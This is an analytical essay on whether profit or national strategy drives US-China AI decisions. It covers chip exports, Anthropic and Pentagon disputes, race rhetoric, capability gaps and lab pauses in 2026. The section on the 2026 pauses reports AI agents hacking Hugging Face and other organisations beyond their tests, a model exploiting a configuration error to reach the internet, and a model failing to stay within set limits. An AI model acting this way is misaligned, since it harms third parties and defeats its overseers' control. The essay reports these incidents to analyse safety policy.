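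Stopping may also have cost Nvidia very little. Customers with headquarters in China brought in $7.9 billion, about 8 percent of its revenue, in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). The bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that the rules would not reduce revenue at all, because so many other customers are waiting for its newest chips. If she is right, Nvidia can turn Chinese customers away at almost no cost, so its decision to do so is very weak evidence about its motives.

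### Do sales keep China dependent?

Huang makes a strategic argument for selling. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that a total ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. If Nvidia sells in China, Chinese programmers who write software for its chips have a reason to keep buying them, and its Chinese competitors, chiefly Huawei, lose customers whose money would pay for better designs. David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House, also said that sales discourage Chinese chip makers from trying harder to catch up, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia δεν έχει πωλήσει ακόμα τα τσιπ N200 στην Κίνα*. If they are right, the profitable choice also protects the American lead.

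This argument depends on the probability, q, that China does become dependent. Suppose the United States earns 2 from a sale (V), the computing power is worth 6 to China, and China would later lose 5 if it became dependent. China's expected gain (W) is then 6 − 5q. Under the formula V + k(V − W), where k is how much the United States cares about staying ahead, the sale is worth 2 + k(5q − 4) to the United States. If k is zero, the United States always sells. If k is 1, it sells when q is above 0.4, and if k is extremely large, it sells only when q is above about 0.8. Two officials who care equally about staying ahead can therefore disagree about selling because they disagree about q, and a company that earns the 2 has an obvious reason to think q is high.

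There are good reasons to think q is low. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls, so it wanted to replace foreign chips even when it could buy them freely. Beijing has also tried to import chips without becoming dependent on them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* recounts a July report that officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. China would then use American chips for training, which its own chips do worst, while Chinese chip makers kept the inference customers they were best able to serve.

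American officials also weakened the strategy by describing it in public. In July 2025 Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Within weeks Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20, and press reports linked this to his remarks.

Still, Huang has a point about what a ban would do. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026), Chen Jing of a Chinese research institute says that Nvidia will lose its advantage once developers have adapted their software to Chinese chips. But he says switching is much harder for training, where thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in presenting American pressure as futile, which makes his admission about training more credible.

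Unlike Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had less computing power, so both men recommend a policy that suits their own companies.

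### China turns chips away

In early 2026, Chinese officials told the country's AI companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, and then allowed them only in "special circumstances", Tom's Hardware reports. A government that cared mainly about those companies' profits would have let them buy the best chips they could get. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two unnamed people told Reuters. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would be only $4,000 a chip, when a server containing eight of them had cost about $300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the number may be wrong.

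By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person quoted by CNA. A Chinese company that needed 10,000 chips would have paid roughly $750 million more than a year earlier. American controls also contributed to the shortage, so Beijing was not responsible for the whole increase.

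The companies clearly wanted Nvidia's products, and their motive was profit, but the state held them back. Several large companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

Beijing may have been afraid that Washington would cut off supplies again. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. Robert Jervis described the same fear in countries that try to secure wartime supplies in advance. Beijing could also be protecting a young industry that it expects to be profitable later, or seeking better terms from Washington. Even so, this is the clearest of the six cases of a government accepting harm to its own companies for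 the sake of national position.

Beijing's decision to pass up available H200s also suggests that it does not expect the first country to build AGI to win permanently. If it did, it would have taken every H200 it could get and put off supporting Huawei.

### Anthropic's Chinese-owned customers

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its models, including China. The ban applied wherever the customer operated, and no law required it. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei later said several hundred million. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion at the time, so a loss of $250 million would have been about 5 percent of revenue.

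A company that wanted only profit would normally have kept these customers. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force them to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military. But it also had a commercial worry, that they would use its models to train competing ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

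The ban probably cost Anthropic less than the company stated. Anthropic was short of computing power and could use some of the capacity the ban freed up to serve other customers. It had also won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million two months earlier, and a firm line on China probably helped it in Washington. The ban is still decent evidence that Anthropic would give up some revenue for strategic reasons, though both estimates of the cost come from the company.

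### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Neither profit nor strategic advantage explains Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon very well. Anthropic barred the armed forces from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026 Amodei refused to drop the two restrictions. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

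A company that wanted only profit would probably have given in. The contract was small, but the designation threatened Anthropic's sales to companies that work for the armed forces, and its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A company that mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead of China militarily would also have given in.

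Anthropic may have acted on principle, or its leaders may have expected employees and customers to reward them for refusing. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, but the leaders could not have counted on that.

The government also gave something up, because its own staff were using Claude. It wanted to make sure that no supplier could veto a military operation. The dispute was about power, but power over an American company, and it had little to do with China directly. Other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon, so the government lost much less than it would have otherwise.

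On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. In June Trump applied the Pentagon's position more widely, using the memorandum to direct agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system the armed forces rely on.

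### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise on 4 February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

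Their explanation was strategic, but Google also had a commercial reason. That July it won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million, only about 0.06 percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. Military cloud computing is a bigger business, and Google already shared a contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. Google might have removed the pledge even if China had no AI industry, just to keep up with American competitors, so this case does not separate the two motives.

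Google's original pledge is more revealing than its reversal, because Google gave up military business to make it. Employees whose skills the company needed had pressed for the pledge. If employees had less influence by 2025, that could explain the reversal just as well as strategic advantage or profit does.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of many of their models, so anyone can run them without paying the developer. One might expect a profit-seeking company to charge for them. A state that wanted to weaken American AI companies would welcome free alternatives to their products, and China's AI Plus policy does encourage open-source AI.

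Giving a model away can be good business. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a popular model attracts customers to its data centres. Users can also run a free model on their own hardware, which helps a company that is short of chips and reassures foreign customers who would not send their data to China. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025, which suggests that it chooses whichever option is more profitable.

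Publishing weights can also embarrass the developer. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. A government directing these releases might have been more careful. If Beijing stopped a company from closing its models to start charging for them, that would be better evidence of a state strategy.

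### What six cases can settle

Profit alone does not explain all of these decisions. China's government held back its own companies, and Anthropic turned away paying customers and then defied the Pentagon. But six well-known cases cannot show how often this happens. These cases made the news because someone gave up money, broke a promise or changed a policy. A company that quietly sells to a questionable customer usually attracts no attention.

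The answer can also depend on the date. American chip policy appeared to put commerce ahead of security in December 2025, but the reverse in November 2026.

The companies' sacrifices were fairly small, too. Anthropic was willing to give up roughly 5 percent of its revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, but we can't tell from this whether it would give up half. None of these cases comes close to testing the main question about AI, which is whether a power motive could sustain spending of hundreds of billions of dollars.

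A fairer test would look at every decision of one kind, and the American chip licences come closest to allowing that. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, a share that the former official Chris McGuire calls "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But we would need to know those companies' share of the chips requested to tell whether officials were stricter or more lenient with them than with other buyers. If they requested 60 percent of the chips, for example, officials were stricter with them.

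| Decision | For profit | For strategic position | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government on AI chips for China | Sell | Refuse, unless sales create dependence | Banned, partly allowed, then tightened | Trade bargaining, lobbying |
| Chinese government on Nvidia imports | Let companies buy | Favour domestic chips | Let in small quantities | Protecting a young industry |
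| Anthropic on Chinese-owned customers | Keep them | Refuse them | Refused | Fear of copying, scarce computing power |
| Anthropic on the Pentagon's terms | Accept | Accept | Refused | Principle, reputation |
| Google on its weapons pledge | Drop it | Drop it | Dropped it | Less pressure from employees |
| Chinese companies on model weights | Charge, unless free release sells something else | Release | Released many, kept some closed | Chip shortage, foreign distrust |

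## Is the race with China a cause of fast AI development or an argument used to defend it?

AI companies often say that strict regulation would let China overtake the United States. Critics reply that the companies would build just as fast without Chinese competition, and that they bring it up because the argument is effective. If the critics are right, better relations between the two countries would do little to slow AI development.

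### What companies gain from the argument

Mark Zuckerberg used this argument early. In 2018 he testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* contrasts this with his jog around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, when he was courting the Chinese government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adds that his notes for the hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

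Opponents of later rules made the same argument. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare reported that in 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI plan that March, and cited the country in support of every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

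The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that these companies benefit when a government treats them as national assets. They can get public support and present demands for accountability as harmful to the country. They may also become "too strategically important" to fail, so the government would have to rescue them if their investments went badly.

The prospect of a government rescue could speed up AI development even if nobody at the company cares about China. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and has an even chance of bringing in either 16 or nothing. It brings in 8 on average, so investors should refuse. If they expect the government to repay half the cost after a failure, the average rises to 10.5, and they should build. An insincere argument about China can therefore speed up development by changing what governments do for companies.

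But not all of the industry benefits. AI Now points out that export controls, which are based on the same fear of China, closed off a large market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy.

Companies have also used China as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes the chief executive of DeepMedia AI warning senators not to copy China's rules. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that American rules would give China the lead, since China regulates AI too. Abiri explains that in July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license generative AI services, but kept strict content rules and still requires security assessments.

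Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows companies down, and moving fast without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites the fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good reason to doubt that speed brings lasting security, although a supporter of racing would see the same figures as a reason to hurry. His case that regulation does little harm to innovation is weaker, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules.

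### How far behind is China?

Several groups have tried to measure how close China is to the United States in AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index and uses it to estimate how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, did something similar for DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models' hacking skills, and Clark (2026) reports the results in *Import AI 465*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but AISI ran the tests.

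ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's figure because American companies often keep their best models private for months before release. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* considers how far the gap might widen after the tighter chip rules of November 2026 and new defences against distillation.

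| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, on a broad index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, on several benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026, from Clark | Two Chinese open models and leading closed models, on 70 hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Epoch's figure, adjusted for unreleased models | About 9 months |
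| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models after the new restrictions | Up to 9 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap in months. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. Suppose a Chinese model released in June scores 50, and the American frontier scored 48 in December and 54 in March. The gap is six months measured from the December model and three measured from the March one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 50 in January, which gives a gap of five months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitting lines like this because the other methods either overstate or understate the gap.

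It also matters which models people compare. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. An American open model would count too, so this is not necessarily the gap between China and the United States, though people sometimes treat it that way because many leading open models are Chinese.

Measuring the gap in percentages is even less reliable. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. In November, the best American model scored 65 on testing company Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28 percent lower. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models, but a percentage also depends on where a scale starts.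 On Epoch's index, where GPT-5.2 scores about 152, the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 5 percent. A gap of a few percent can therefore represent many months of work.

Developers' own claims can mislead as well. Moonshot AI said in July 2026 that its new model, Kimi K3, was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on testing by the UK and US governments, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. Hacking is only one skill, so both claims could be partly true.

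### Does a small gap mean there is a race?

The measurements support part of the companies' argument. China is close enough that the United States would lose much of its lead if it paused for long, and AI already has military and cyber uses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The historian Niall Ferguson treats the race as real and describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026).

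An argument can be both self-serving and true. An arms maker who warns that a neighbouring country is hostile wants to sell weapons, but the country may still be hostile.

But the seven-month gap in what companies can do doesn't show what the Chinese government wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor and leading critic of the race story, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Beijing's strategy puts long-term development first. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race for global dominance largely "a fiction" because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. Some newer evidence supports this view. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to concentrate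 computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

China could also stay close without a state-led sprint, because following takes fewer resources than leading. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk suspects the benefit of following is larger, because Chinese companies can also copy published techniques and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. If so, American companies partly determine how fast China advances. When they hurry because China is close behind, they also give Chinese companies better models to learn from sooner.

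People who agree about the size of the gap still disagree about regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the lead at about six months but cautioned that the push to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

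Sacks's conclusion depends on whether a rule would delay releases or slow research. Suppose a rule held back every finished American model for three months of testing while work on the next one continued. Even if Chinese companies didn't slow down, the American lead in released models would fall from seven months to four and then stay there. A rule that slowed research would shrink the lead further each year.

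### Telling a cause from a pretext

One clue to whether companies believe the argument about racing China is when they make it. They are probably trying to stop regulation if they bring up China mainly when lawmakers propose a bill, but they may really be worried if they do so after a strong Chinese model appears. AI Now says the argument often appears when the industry is resisting regulation, citing a proposed federal data protection law and a 2022 package of antitrust reforms. But companies say more about everything when Congress is considering a bill, so a fair test would compare the share of their statements that mention China when there is a bill to oppose with the share when there isn't.

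The Trump administration gives a clear example of a justification that came after the decision. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right. R1 cannot have been the reason for the revocation, although officials may already have been worried about China.

In other cases the same people seem to have been both sincere and self-interested. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. But Elon Musk raised China's AI plan privately with his OpenAI colleagues in the summer of that year, when he had no official to persuade.

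Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race depending on what they sell, as Nvidia and Anthropic do over chip exports. This suggests that their interests shape how they use the argument, but it doesn't suggest that they disbelieve it. Anthropic, at least, gave up some revenue when it refused Chinese-owned customers.

The argument also persuades only people who already fear China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer. If she is right, companies may be using China as a pretext while the lawmakers they persuade actually fear it. In that case, the power motive belongs mainly to the government. The argument doesn't always succeed, however, since Congress did not enact the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

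A real fear of falling behind should also ease as the lead grows. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, she writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She thinks the cause is anxiety more than calculation. People point to China's huge electricity supply, for example, but extra power does not fix Chinese companies' shortage of advanced chips. The fear would then be sincere but inaccurate, as it was during the missile gap, when American officials overestimated a rival. The new restrictions offer a partial test of her view. If the American lead grows from four months to nine and officials are just as afraid, the size of the lead is probably not what worries them.

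The existing studies don't settle whether the race with China causes fast AI development or is an argument used to defend it. Transformer's article draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others on how the technology industry used the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* sorts testimony from the Senate hearings into themes. This kind of research can show that the argument is common and whom it helps, but it can't show how often companies would have made it if they had nothing to gain from it.

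### When rivals believe the story

Talk of a race can start a real one, even if the talk is insincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave made this argument in 2018 in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, where they treated such talk as a danger separate from the dangers of racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, published in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

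Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that the United States is racing for a decisive lead. They expect a government that is racing to talk about dominance 90 percent of the time, and one that isn't racing to do so 30 percent of the time, to please voters or companies. Hearing such talk should raise their estimate to 25 percent. In the earlier stag-hunt example, a state was better off building once it thought there was more than a one in six chance that its rival was building, so an estimate of 25 percent would be enough to make China build.

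The result changes if Chinese leaders think American politicians talk about dominance 90 percent of the time whatever they are doing. The leaders then learn nothing from the talk, and their estimate stays at 10 percent. Exaggeration is therefore most dangerous when a rival takes it seriously. Chinese officials presumably discount some American speeches, but export controls are harder to dismiss because they reduce American companies' sales. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly including over Taiwan.

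One person's account suggests that American talk of a race affects debate in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that Trump's new AI plan, which began by describing a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. But even after years of such talk, China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so if the talk is pushing China to race, it is doing so slowly.

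Talk of a race can also make a rival distrust proposals to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow their progress, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that both sides of this debate want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, says American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

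Global Times quoted no Chinese expert who disagreed, and its article is not good evidence of what China's leaders privately think. But the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. If Chinese officials share this suspicion, they will see even a sincere American offer to slow down as a trick. Similarly, after Nixon gave up biological weapons, many Soviet leaders assumed that the United States was cheating.

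## Have competitors slowed down, and what would let them do it together?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026 while competitors carried on, so rivalry does not always keep a company from pausing. Most of these pauses were short, though, and both companies have safety policies whose requirements depend on what their rivals do.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

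Anthropic once promised to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* similarly takes precautions only as far as its lead allows.

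OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and announce the change. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must remain more careful than the rival.

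The argument for this provision is that withholding a dangerous model prevents little harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. That is reasonable if the main danger is criminals using the model, but not if the model might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds a second danger. The provision could also let one careless company lower everyone's standards. Suppose four companies have this provision and safeguards rated 8 out of 10. If a fifth company releases a model with safeguards rated 3, the other four could drop to 4, provided they judged the extra risk to be small.

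We can't infer much about motive from either policy, because a company would want this freedom whether it feared losing customers or feared a careless rival controlling AI.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The two-week pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

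Anthropic had a similar problem and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated training tasks) for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of all its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed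 on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic made the longest delay, moving the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails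 in new essay*).

Anthropic continued small-scale research and development while it delayed pretraining its next model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also said it would delay pretraining further if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

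| Pause | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, part of its reinforcement learning | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, riskier training environments | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Shelved |
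| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |

No company clearly lost its position because of these pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 less than a week after it restarted its largest run. OpenAI's sales later stalled, and the main reason seems to be that GPT-6.2 was disappointing. GPT-6.1 Astra might have sold better, so shelving it could have reduced sales.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may instead have been responding to Amodei's statement, in the same announcement, that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell that day.

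Competitors did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's announcement. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead.

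The five pauses show that a company in a race can stop. But four of them followed an incident or a failed test, and even a car maker facing fierce competition stops its production line after a serious accident, because another accident could cost more than the delay. Anthropic's November decision is better evidence of restraint because nothing had forced it. Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI in revenue, so the decision was consistent with the February policy of pausing only when ahead.

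### Proposals to slow down together

Employees of frontier AI companies called for coordination before Amodei did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). People can support building that capacity even if they disagree about whether to slow down yet.

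Amodei went further in September. He had previously seen little point in a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI had started to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

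He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI soon followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's permission, because companies that agree to hold back their products look like a cartel under competition law. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

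Amodei argued that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted tighter export controls, better protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger. But he also says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could not delay by a year or two and stay ahead unless something also slowed China.

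Export controls might let American and Chinese laboratories slow down together. Anthropic has argued that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in the controls. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would also have less to copy. If copying supplies half of their progress, they would need 14 months instead of seven to close a seven-month gap after a complete American stop. In the blog post *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could set the pace alone, saying that no other country can produce a frontier model.

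The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also recommends starting in the US and moving to an international arrangement as early as possible. It considers two kinds of rule. The first would limit companies according to how risky their work is, which would give them a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient. But officials would have to judge the risk, and they might do so badly or abuse the power. The second would set how companies divide their computing power among different uses, which is cruder but leaves less to officials' judgement.

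In November, Amodei (2026) added a proposal for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He wants companies at or near the frontier to carry out mandatory risk assessments and undergo outside audits, and the authorities to have the power to block a model they judge unsafe. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety research.

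A waiting period slows a company more when its models follow one another quickly. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and can't begin serious work on the next until the wait is over. A wait of 14 days would lengthen each cycle by about 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. As AI takes over more of the research and the cycles shorten, the same wait would have a larger effect, which is presumably why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

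### Objections from Trump and others

Trump refused to slow down, repeating that whoever wins AI wins. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replies with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly complains that expensive rules suit established companies with plenty of lawyers. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but the rules would begin to apply to a start-up just as it became a serious competitor.

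Several critics distrust Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted that an earlier Anthropic call for restraint came days after the company reportedly filed for that sale. A company in the lead has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together. That is a good argument against letting Anthropic write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether slowing down would be wise.

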